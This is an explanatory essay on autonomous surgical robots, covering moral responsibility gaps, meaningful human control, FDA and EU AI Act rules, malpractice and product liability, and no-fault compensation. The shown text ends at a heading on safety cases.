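If a surgical robot injures a patient and nobody is to blame, this could be a responsibility gap or plain bad luck. Careful surgeons also sometimes injure patients without deserving blame, and we don't usually call that a responsibility gap. Porter quotes a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that separates the two. There is a gap only if a machine that is at most a very limited agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible.

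If "deserves blame" replaces "responsible", the definition gives different results for two versions of the injury. In the first, scarring has fused the ducts so deceptively that the most careful surgeon would have made the same cut. No surgeon would have deserved blame, so the injury is bad luck. In the second, the duct is in plain view, and the robot cuts it because of the reflection from the clip. A surgeon who cut a duct she could plainly see would have been careless and deserved blame, but nobody deserves blame for the robot's cut, so there is a gap.

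The people who approved the robot knew that learned systems sometimes make mistakes no human would make. They accepted that risk, so they have to answer for such mistakes. But answering for a justified risk is different from deserving the blame that a careless surgeon would deserve. This leaves a narrow gap in blame, which closes quickly because the manufacturer and the hospital know about the problem after the first such injury. If they do nothing and a second patient is injured in the same way, they are to blame.

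*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it might not matter much if nobody is morally responsible for what a machine does. People hold one another responsible partly to prevent further harm, but a programmer may be able to correct a machine without anyone being punished. They also do it to affirm that the victim matters, but there are other ways to do that, such as a funeral, which honours a dead soldier whether or not anybody was to blame for his death.

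The point about prevention is only partly convincing, because correcting the software comes after the injury, but the prospect of blame may make people more careful beforehand. The comparison with a funeral fits surgery less well, since most patients with a bile duct injury survive and want to know what happened. Porter's view is more useful. Even if nobody is to blame, the manager and the engineers owe the patient an explanation of why they thought the risk was worth taking.

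### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design robots and hospitals so that somebody will always be responsible after an injury. This is one aim of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners against these weapons worried that governments would claim a human was in charge when all she did was press a button whenever a light came on. She would have some effect on what happened, but she wouldn't know enough to make a real decision.

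Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

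Tracking extends the test of changing one fact at a time from a single mind or machine to a whole system, including the people around the robot and the rules they work under. The test is whether the hospital and the robot together would respond if the facts were different.

This makes the test easier to pass. A robot that can't detect fear may still be part of a system that responds to it, if an adviser talks to every patient beforehand and cancels the operation for anyone who doesn't want it. Booking staff can give the theatre to a sicker patient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar suggestion about self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists, which a city could put in separate lanes. A hospital could similarly scan every patient's bile ducts in advance and send patients with unusual anatomy to a surgeon elsewhere.

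But people outside the operating room can respond only to what they learn in time. Of the seven facts that might change a surgeon's decision, five can be discovered before the first incision. The other two are sudden bleeding and unclear anatomy. With nobody watching, the robot has to respond to those by itself, and if it doesn't, the hospital can't make up for the failure.

### Whose reasons should the system follow?

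The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately don't specify whose. They could be those of its users, its designers or the legislators who regulate it. A system can be under meaningful human control even when it serves bad goals. Suppose a commander who wants to break the laws of war uses a weapon because it can't comply with them. The weapon does what he wants, he understands it, and he is clearly guilty of the crime.

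A hospital could misuse a robot in the same way. If the manager wanted as many operations as possible, a robot that operated on everyone with a gallstone and a signed consent form would follow her reasons very well. She would be easy to blame, but blaming her would do little to help her patients.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that "reasons" is ambiguous here. It can mean motivating reasons, which are the considerations that actually move someone to act, or normative reasons, which really count for or against an action. The manager's wish to fill the theatre is a motivating reason, while the patient's ulcer is a normative reason not to remove her gallbladder, even if nobody in the hospital has thought of it. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that a system designed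 to follow people's motives would be outside our control in an important sense.

He seems to be right about surgery, because a robot that faithfully carried out its owner's mistakes would not be under the sort of control that patients need. But his interpretation makes the test harder to apply. Engineers can find out what a manager wants by asking her, but they can't find out what really counts in favour of an operation that way, and people will sometimes disagree about it.

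### What a supervising surgeon has to do

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues work out what such control would require of a surgeon at the lower levels of the 2017 scale.

| Level | The surgeon's duties |
|---|---|
| 0 | Check that the robot's scaled and steadied movements are the ones she intended |
| 1 | Judge the robot's corrections to her movements, and override them if necessary |
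| 2 | Choose the task, watch the robot perform it, and step in promptly if something goes wrong |
| 3 | Understand and compare the robot's proposed strategies, and decide in time whether to approve one |

She also needs enough time and information to do these things properly. Otherwise, she is like the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

The duties vary within a level too. At level 1, a surgeon has to check more often if the robot learned the forbidden regions itself than if she marked them. At level 2, a robot that stitches intestine needs closer attention than one that mills bone, because soft tissue moves less predictably. At level 3, she may need the robot to explain its strategies, especially if it learned them from other robots' operations rather than from surgeons.

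Ficuciello and colleagues use these duties to decide who is responsible after an injury. A surgeon who neglected them may be responsible if proper attention would have prevented the harm. If she carried them out carefully, investigators should consider whether other people, such as the manufacturer's engineers, are responsible.

The duties also conflict with one of the main reasons for automating surgery. Robots could let less experienced surgeons offer operations only a few experts can now perform, such as joining very small blood vessels. But if only those experts can tell when the robot is about to make a mistake, less experienced surgeons can't supervise it properly. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this, and leave the question open.

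They set aside levels 4 and 5 as too speculative, with one partial exception. In some emergencies, such as severe bleeding from an aneurysm (a weak, bulging artery), a robot might act so much faster than a surgeon that waiting for her approval would harm the patient. They suggest a new level between 3 and 4, called "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which a robot could plan and carry out a limited task without approval. This level covers only part of an operation, and a surgeon would presumably do the rest.

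### Could a robot without live supervision pass?

All the duties in the table belong to a surgeon who is present or at least watching. If meaningful human control consists of these duties, an unsupervised robot is by definition not under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are more permissive. The two philosophers discuss opposing views on autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before the weapon makes it, while Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before they send the weapon out. Live supervision corresponds to Asaro's position, and institutional oversight to Roorda's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being nearby, but they doubt that existing procedures would ensure commanders understood the weapons well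 enough.

In their account of tracing, they imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for how the army uses it, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. The same gap could arise in the gallbladder case. The engineer might know that her robot confuses the ducts in badly scarred tissue, but assume that the hospital will keep such patients away from it. The manager might know that she will have to answer for any injuries, but believe that the robot can remove any gallbladder. Each would be relying on the other, which would put patients with badly scarred gallbladders at risk.

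Porter would probably not call this a gap. Both women helped to delegate the operation, so both have to answer for it, and they were probably negligent in not talking to each other. The two views differ less than they seem to, because someone who was merely in a position to understand also meets the tracing condition. The manager was arguably in that position if she could easily have asked about scarred tissue, but she was not if the manufacturer kept the information secret.

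Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a pilot who will depend on automatic systems must find out before takeoff whether they will let her do what she ought to do, and that the systems' designers must make this reasonably easy to find out. The manager of an unsupervised surgical robot would have a similar duty to find out which patients it can safely treat, what it does when the camera fails, and who can take over if it stops halfway.

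To be morally responsible for what the robot does, a hospital director may not need to be able to explain in detail why its neural network took one duct for another, which is a lot to ask of one person and may be impossible for anyone. She can't explain how a human surgeon's brain recognises a duct either. When she employs a surgeon, she needs to know in which situations the surgeon is reliable, and she could in principle know the same about a robot.

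Someone could therefore be morally responsible for a robot without live supervision, but only in a narrow range of operations. The robot would have to respond by itself to every important change that might occur after the first incision, and the hospital would have to deal with the rest beforehand. A named person would have to understand the robot's limits, accept responsibility for what it does, and have the power to withdraw it. Robots like SRT-H would not meet these conditions, because they can't stop and reconsider.

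### Whom would people blame?

The public and philosophers may disagree about who is to blame. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the iRobotSurgeon survey, which 2,191 people from 78 countries completed during 2020. The researchers found some of them through social media and paid others a dollar each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Everyone read five stories in which a patient comes to harm and chose who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party.

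| Story | What the robot decided | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating by remote control cuts a major blood vessel | Nothing | Surgeon 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope misleads a surgeon about where a blood vessel is | Nothing | Manufacturer 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a screw in the spine, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | How to carry out the surgeon's plan | Manufacturer 63.4% |
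| A robot replaces a hip as planned while a surgeon supervises, but the pain gets worse | How to plan and perform the operation | Surgeon 45.6% |
| A robot uses a technique that it invented for pancreatic cancer, and can't manage a complication | Everything | Manufacturer 36.7%, surgeon 33.4%, hospital 23.3% |

Jamjoom and colleagues sort the stories into three levels of autonomy. Their top level is for robots that perform whole operations with little or no supervision, and corresponds roughly to levels 4 and 5 of the six-level scale. It includes both the hip and the cancer stories. Across these two stories, respondents blamed the surgeon in 39.5% of answers, the manufacturer in 25.1% and the hospital in 21.3%.

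These combined figures don't show that people blame the surgeon most when a robot works alone. The surgeon in the hip story recommended the operation and supervised it, so it is not surprising that many respondents blamed her. In the cancer story, which is closer to the case of an unsupervised robot, slightly more people chose the manufacturer than the surgeon, and no answer came near a majority.

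Still, a third of respondents blamed the surgeon in the cancer story, who had only referred the patient. Jamjoom and colleagues connect this with what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Jamjoom and colleagues also cite an experiment on cars that a human and a machine drive together, in which people blamed the human more when both made a mistake.

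The survey is weaker evidence of a crumple zone than it may seem. Jamjoom and colleagues classify the decision to operate on the cancer patient as the robot's, but respondents read that a surgeon had referred the patient for the procedure, and may have thought she should have known not to. They could choose only one answer, so someone who thought the surgeon 10% responsible could not say so. The sample also overrepresented men, highly educated people and people with medical training, and respondents who worked in healthcare were somewhat more likely to blame the surgeon.

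Just under 3% of the answers (308 of 10,955) were that nobody was responsible, though respondents could give this answer only by choosing "another party" and writing it in. The low share suggests that people would find someone to blame after a real injury. But they may do so even when nobody deserves blame, so the result doesn't refute the argument for a responsibility gap.

In the gallbladder case, the person blamed could easily be the family doctor or the nurse who loaded the robot's clips, because they are the people the patient met. A hospital might also appoint a surgeon to supervise twelve robots at once on a wall of screens. If two of them reached the bile duct at the same time, she could not check both properly, but she would still be the named supervisor for all twelve operations. Patients would have someone to blame, but very little of the protection that a supervising surgeon is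 supposed to provide.

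## What would the law require, and who would have to pay for an injury?

If the robot cuts a patient's bile duct, the patient may need further surgery and months off work, and finding someone to blame does not cover the cost of either. A hospital or manufacturer may be liable even if nobody who works there deserves blame, but it is also possible that nobody is liable. In the United States, liability depends partly on how the robot was authorized for use.

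### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, with the riskiest in Class III. A new surgical robot can reach the market by one of three main routes.

- 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, which is called its predicate.
- De Novo classification. This is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but poses only a low or moderate risk. Once the FDA has accepted it, later devices can use it as their predicate.
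- Premarket approval. This is for Class III devices. The manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 44 went through the FDA's 510(k) process and five through De Novo. All were in Class II, and only 19 came with clinical testing data. The FDA could be fairly relaxed about the more automated robots because the surgeon still makes the final decision. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which stresses that the surgeon is in control and therefore responsible for safety.

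A level 5 robot would probably need premarket approval. Under 510(k), a new device must not raise different questions of safety from its predicate, and a robot that replaces the surgeon's judgement plainly does. The De Novo route would require the FDA to accept that a robot operating without human supervision poses only a moderate risk.

A manufacturer might instead try to reach full autonomy in small steps. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of 510(k) clearances, each for a modest change, ends with a device very unlike the first. One version of a robot might propose a plan for the surgeon to approve. The next might carry out its plan unless she objected within a minute, and the one after that might give her ten seconds. The FDA would have to notice which of these steps had, in effect, taken the decision away from the surgeon.

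The small steps would also be cheaper. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of $31 million under 510(k) and $94 million with premarket approval. Clearance took ten months from the first filing, while approval took 54 months from the first contact with the FDA. (The two periods start at different points, so the real difference in time is smaller than it looks.)

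Recent FDA guidance on AI mostly concerns how manufacturers document and change their software. In December 2024 the agency finalised guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, so that it doesn't have to apply again for each one. Such a plan could help a manufacturer correct a robot quickly after an injury, but the guidance provides no special route to authorisation for a machine that works without a doctor.

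A manufacturer also could not avoid FDA regulation of the diagnostic software by calling it advice. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute, and an unsupervised robot would not meet it because no professional would be there to review its recommendations.

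### A device that practises medicine

The FDA regulates medical devices, such as scalpels, but leaves the practice of medicine to the states, which license doctors, and to the profession. Yang and colleagues point out that a level 5 robot, and possibly a level 4 one, would be a device that also practises medicine. They would therefore have the FDA certify the design as safe and the medical profession license the robot.

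Dividing the work this way is sensible, but some of the most important abilities would need checking by both bodies. Recognising the critical view of safety, for example, requires both image processing, which a device regulator would test, and surgical judgement, which a licensing board would examine. Each body could easily assume that the other had checked that ability.

Licensing would also work differently for a robot. An examination for surgeons tests a small sample of the cases they will face, on the assumption that someone who does well on those can handle similar ones. That assumption is much less safe for a machine-learning system, which may pass the examination and then fail because of a reflection off a metal clip. Suspending the robot's licence could close operating theatres in every hospital that had bought it, so a board might hesitate longer than it would over a single surgeon,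 even though every copy of the robot would have the same fault.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, develop the idea of licensing for generative AI, though they consider independent practice perhaps still "a stretch". Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how their scheme would work:

1. The AI passes technical tests of defined abilities, the equivalent of a doctor's board examinations.
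2. It works under supervision in an accredited centre, the equivalent of a residency.
3. Its licence specifies what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those things it will allow, and can switch the system off if results are poor.
5. The developer repeats the tests every year and reports clinical results to a licensing board, which can require corrections or revoke the licence.

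Bressman and colleagues also propose that the supervising clinician and her institution be liable for higher-risk functions, and that liability move to the developer as the AI becomes more autonomous, for instance in lower-risk functions. An unsupervised surgical robot combines high risk with high autonomy, so the two parts of the proposal conflict, and there would be no supervising clinician to hold liable.

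Other writers want to license AI that works alone. According to Penn LDI, Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Zeke Emanuel endorsed the licensing model in *JAMA* in 2026 and consider it particularly important for systems that set their own goals, make plans and carry them out without human supervision. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that companies are also lobbying for a single federal licence, which would spare them 50 sets of state rules.

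Legislators have so far concentrated on AI that prescribes drugs. The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let an AI system qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the FDA has authorised the system and the state allows it to prescribe. This is close to the dual permission that Yang and colleagues proposed. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. Even if it passed, it would let a surgical robot prescribe drugs but not operate.

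Utah went further in January 2026, when it started a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. A critic writing for Penn LDI objects, arguing that states standardised medical licensing to protect patients from unevenly trained and unproven practitioners, and that the same reasoning applies to AI.

The broadest proposal is the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states written by the Cicero Institute, an American think tank. It would create a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice to license clinical AI, with different rules for systems that inform and systems that act. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricted what AI may do or made it harder to enter the market. This is a poor requirement for surgery, because a minority could block a restriction that most members thought patients needed. A state licence can't replace the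 FDA's permission to sell a device, so a manufacturer would need both.

### What European law would allow

In the European Union, the robot would have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess riskier devices before they go on sale. It puts a treatment device in the highest risk class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples include automated defibrillators, and the description also fits an unsupervised surgical robot.

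The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs such an assessment. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. These people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

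These articles would probably rule out the robot as defined here, because it is hard to see how anyone could oversee it effectively while it is in use if nobody can step in during an operation. A hospital that bought a robot with a stop button but put nobody in charge of it would breach Article 26.

Article 14 could be read more leniently, because it never mentions a clinician and makes the amount of oversight depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A manufacturer might argue that "in use" covers the whole period in which a hospital has the robot, so audits between operations are enough. That argument seems strained for surgery, because an audit can't stop the robot during a cut, and the high risk calls for more oversight. A technician watching from another building might more plausibly satisfy the article. But a robot halfway through a dissection can't halt in a safe state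 unless it can close the patient up by itself or a surgeon can take over. No court appears to have settled how much oversight is enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start of the duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. A robot already on the market by then would have to comply only if its design later changed significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

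The duties might also shrink before they take effect. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including the oversight duty in Article 14, where device law already protects people equally well. Device law has no obvious equivalent to that duty, so limiting it on this ground would be hard to justify. The power doesn't extend to Article 26. A separate Commission proposal could change much more. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

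### Suing the hospital for negligence

Suppose a hospital has obtained every permission it needs, and the robot cuts the wrong duct. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that someone owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. If a surgeon had made the cut, another surgeon would testify about what a competent colleague would have done. The robot has no legal duties, so it can't be negligent. The patient has to find a person or organisation whose carelessness led to the robot's mistake.

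The hospital is the obvious candidate to pay for an injury. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital has four duties of its own: to maintain safe facilities and equipment, to select competent doctors, to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. The judges had people in mind, but if a court applied the duty of oversight to a robot, a hospital that had assigned nobody to watch it would struggle to defend itself.

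Even if the hospital was careless, the patient still has to prove causation. If her lawyers argue that a surgeon should have been watching, in most courts they would have to show that a watching surgeon would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If research showed that supervisors catch 40% of such errors in time, her claim would fail, and so would that of every other patient in her position, even though supervision would have prevented four in ten of their injuries. Some American states let patients recover part of their losses for a lost chance of a better result. Her claim would be easier to win if the duct was in plain view and a reflection misled the robot, because almost any surgeon would have seen that the robot was about to make a mistake.

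O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues write in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (2019) that the operators of such a robot could defend themselves by arguing that its developer supplied inadequate software or made false statements about testing. A hospital that checked the evidence properly and relied on it in good faith might well escape liability. Its position would be weaker if it had ignored warnings or skipped updates. O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend suspending new operations until the hospital has installed all outstanding patches, and never changing the software during surgery. They also recommend keeping a complete record of every operation, which would help a court determine whether the hospital had followed these recommendations.

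The other variants of the gallbladder case need different evidence. If the robot removes a healthy gallbladder, the patient would have to show that a reasonable diagnostic process would have found her ulcer. Records of the robot's movements would be of little use to her, because it may have carried out its surgical plan perfectly.

If the patient would have declined the operation, her claim is about consent. American courts usually treat obtaining informed consent as the doctor's duty. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a surgeon could not delegate the necessary conversation to staff. If that rule applied to a hospital with no surgeon, nobody there could obtain valid consent. Otherwise, a court would have to decide who has the duty instead, and would most likely choose the hospital.

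### When a hospital pays for someone else's mistake

Patients often don't need to show that the hospital itself did anything wrong. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If an employed surgeon carelessly cuts the wrong duct, the patient proves the surgeon's carelessness and the hospital pays. (Many American surgeons are not employees, but a hospital may still be liable if it presented them to the patient as its own.)

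If a robot replaces the surgeon, the patient loses this claim against the hospital, because the robot is not an employee and has not committed a legal wrong that the hospital could be liable for. The patient is worse off, even though her injury is the same and the hospital has more control over how the work is done.

In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) expect support staff to remain essential even with highly autonomous robots, since somebody has to position the patient and select settings. The hospital would be liable if a nurse carelessly loaded the wrong clips. But that liability would not help a patient injured because the robot misread her anatomy, and it would give her lawyers a reason to look for a mistake by the nurse.

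In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed that an organisation using an autonomous system in place of a human assistant should be liable for the system as it would have been for the assistant. A court could then ask whether a competent surgeon would have made the same cut. The hospital would pay for an injury caused by the reflection, but not for one where scarring would have misled any surgeon. The group added that once machines outperform people, courts should compare a machine with other available machines.

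This seems the most natural way to treat the hospital, because it leaves the patient's position roughly unchanged and courts already know how to judge a surgeon's conduct. Its weakness is that some of the robot's mistakes may have no human counterpart. For example, it makes little sense to ask how a competent surgeon would have handled two camera feeds that were half a second out of sync.

### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

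A patient can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product, often without proving that anyone was careless. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect affects a particular robot, such as one that left the factory with a loose camera. A design defect affects every copy, and in many states the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. The third is inadequate warning.

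The duct injury would usually raise a question of design. The patient's experts might argue that the manufacturer should have trained the robot on abnormal anatomy or added an independent check for the critical view of safety. They might also argue that the safer alternative was the same robot with a surgeon watching. The manufacturer would reply that a supervised robot is a different product, useless to a hospital with no surgeon. A court would have to weigh these arguments, and might decide differently for a hospital on an island than for one in a city.

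Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a prescription drug or a specialist device usually fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who decides what is relevant to the patient. With no doctor in between, the manufacturer would have to warn someone else, and there is a precedent for warning the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which concerned an operation with a da Vinci robot, the Supreme Court of Washington held that the manufacturer had to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot. For an unsupervised robot, courts might reasonably require the manufacturer to warn the patient directly too, since nobody else would explain the risk to her.

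The manufacturer would also lose its best defence. Intuitive Surgical can blame the surgeon who moved the instruments, but the maker of an unsupervised robot could blame only the hospital, perhaps for poor maintenance or for using the robot on the wrong patients. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues suggest "Robo-Terms", standard contract terms that would settle in advance which party is responsible for what. These terms are modelled on Incoterms, which divide the costs and risks of shipping goods between buyer and seller. They would prevent many disputes between the companies, but a patient who never signed the contract should not have to depend on it.

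### How federal approval can block a claim

A patient with a strong case may still lose because of federal law. Under a 1976 statute on medical devices, states may not impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. A jury's finding that a design was defective can count as such a requirement. Federal law then overrides the patient's claim, an effect lawyers call pre-emption.

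Whether this happens depends heavily on the route to market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the United States Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker that had come through 510(k), because the FDA had checked mainly whether it was equivalent to an older device. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst during a procedure on a man's heart. That catheter had premarket approval, and the Court blocked the claims against its maker. (For De Novo devices the law is less settled.)

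A level 5 robot would probably need premarket approval, so its patients would be among those least able to sue the manufacturer. They could still bring a "parallel" claim, which requires them to show that the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and that state law also provides a remedy. A patient could bring this claim if the robot's camera did not meet the approved specification, but not if the robot was exactly as the FDA approved it and cut the duct because nobody had tested it with reflective clips. Patients also generally can't sue merely because a manufacturer deceived the FDA. The Supreme Court ruled that out in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), leaving the FDA to punish the deception.

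The Court's justification in *Riegel* has merit. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not the many others it helped, so it may condemn a design that saves lives overall. FDA reviewers can consider both groups, but they decide before the device is in wide use, when they know least about rare failures. And in ordinary surgery, a patient who can't sue the manufacturer may still have a claim against a careless surgeon. With a fully autonomous robot, she can sue only the hospital, which bought an approved device and followed the manufacturer's instructions. If the hospital was reasonably careful, she may get no compensation.

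### The new European rules on defective products

European patients will soon be in a better position. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes.

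The patient has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. In deciding this, a court should consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

Proving a defect in a neural network would be very expensive, so the directive helps her in several ways:

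- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's recordings and test results. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
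- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link with her injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions. Cutting a duct that is in plain view might well count as an obvious malfunction, but cutting one buried in scar tissue probably would not.

The directive doesn't settle how safe a person is entitled to expect a surgical robot to be. Suppose a robot causes major duct injuries as often as surgeons do. The manufacturer could argue that nobody can expect better, so an injury doesn't prove a defect. An injured patient could argue that she was entitled to expect the robot not to cut a duct that any surgeon would have recognised, whatever its average injury rate. Her argument is better for that kind of injury, because a good average doesn't help someone harmed by an avoidable fault. But if courts treated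 every injury as proof of a defect, they would hold robots to a stricter standard than the surgeons they replace.

Manufacturers keep one important defence. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter that the engineers never thought of reflections. If putting a metal clip in front of the camera would have revealed the problem, the defence should fail, and the company would have to pay even if the engineer who led the team deserved no blame. Member states may remove this defence, within limits.

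The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arose after the sale if the defect came from a software update, or the lack of a necessary one, and the manufacturer controlled updates. It owes the patient the same amount even if the hospital was also at fault, and a consent form can't waive her rights. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a robot for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining a robot on data from local patients might count as a substantial modification.

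The directive is less useful for the patient who would have declined the operation. It covers injury from a defective product, and here the robot diagnosed correctly and operated without error. She could argue that a robot that asks for consent badly is defective, but she would still have to persuade a court that an expertly performed operation injured her. National law on consent would probably help her more.

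### The directive that Europe abandoned

Patients who sue a European hospital for negligence will not get the same help with proof. In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

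Claims against hospitals therefore still depend on the law of each country. Some countries already make it easier for patients to prove their case. In Germany, for instance, a court presumes that a provider made an error if the injury came from a risk the provider could fully control, and courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. A hospital would object that nobody can fully control a robot that learned its own way of recognising ducts. A German court might accept this argument or answer that the hospital chose to use such a robot.

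A European patient will find it easier to get evidence from the manufacturer than from the hospital, so they may sue the manufacturer even when the hospital's decision to operate without a surgeon was the more serious mistake.

### Paying without finding fault

Some countries compensate injured patients whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand's public accident scheme has compensated patients for a "treatment injury" since 1974, and in return they generally can't sue for damages. Sweden's patient insurance scheme pays when an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury. The Swedish test would suit the robot fairly well, because it compares what happened with what a good surgeon would have done and doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

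Even these schemes assume that a clinician is involved. New Zealand's definition of a treatment injury covers people who seek or receive treatment from a registered health professional, or receive it at one's direction. A robot is not registered, though the family doctor's referral might still bring the gallbladder patient within the scheme. Legislators would do better to amend the definition than to leave her cover uncertain.

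A country without a general compensation scheme could create one just for autonomous surgery and fund it with a charge on each operation. If the robots performed 5,000 operations a year and injured five patients, and the fund owed each patient an average of $500,000, it would need $2.5 million a year, or $500 per operation, before administrative costs. The new product liability directive already allows member states to use similar schemes on a smaller scale, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

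The main advantage of no-fault compensation is that patients are paid sooner and don't have to hire an expert in neural networks. The usual objection is that companies will take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. The fund can partly address this by charging more for robots that injure more patients, though the charge will be unreliable when injuries are as rare as five in 5,000. Lawsuits can also force a manufacturer to hand over documents it would prefer to keep private, so a scheme that barred them would need investigators with the power to demand those documents. With adjusted charges and such investigators, no-fault compensation looks like the best remedy for patients injured by a robot that everyone had handled carefully, because they are the most likely to lose in court.

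### Making the robot a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. The Commission did not take it up, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

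A robot would not have to be conscious or capable of guilt to be a legal person. A company is a legal person, although it has no feelings and nobody thinks it could deserve a prison sentence. If personhood meant that a robot could commit a legal wrong, the hospital could be vicariously liable for it, as it can be for a surgeon's. But legislators can make the hospital liable directly, as the Commission's expert group recommended, without making the robot a legal person.

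A robot would own only what somebody gave it, so it might not be able to pay for an injury it caused. Suppose its manufacturer registered it as a legal person with $1 million in its account, and it caused an injury that cost $3 million. If the robot alone were liable, the patient would be $2 million short, and the manufacturer would owe her nothing even if it had billions in the bank. Legislators could require the robot to carry enough insurance, but the manufacturer or the hospital would pay the premiums, and the law could just as well require them to insure the robot in their own names.

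## What evidence would show that the robot is safe enough?

Before a hospital lets a robot operate with nobody watching, someone has to show that injuries such as bile duct damage will be rare, and that the robot will respond safely to patients its makers did not plan for. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often use a safety case to show that a system is safe enough.

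### Claim, argument and evidence

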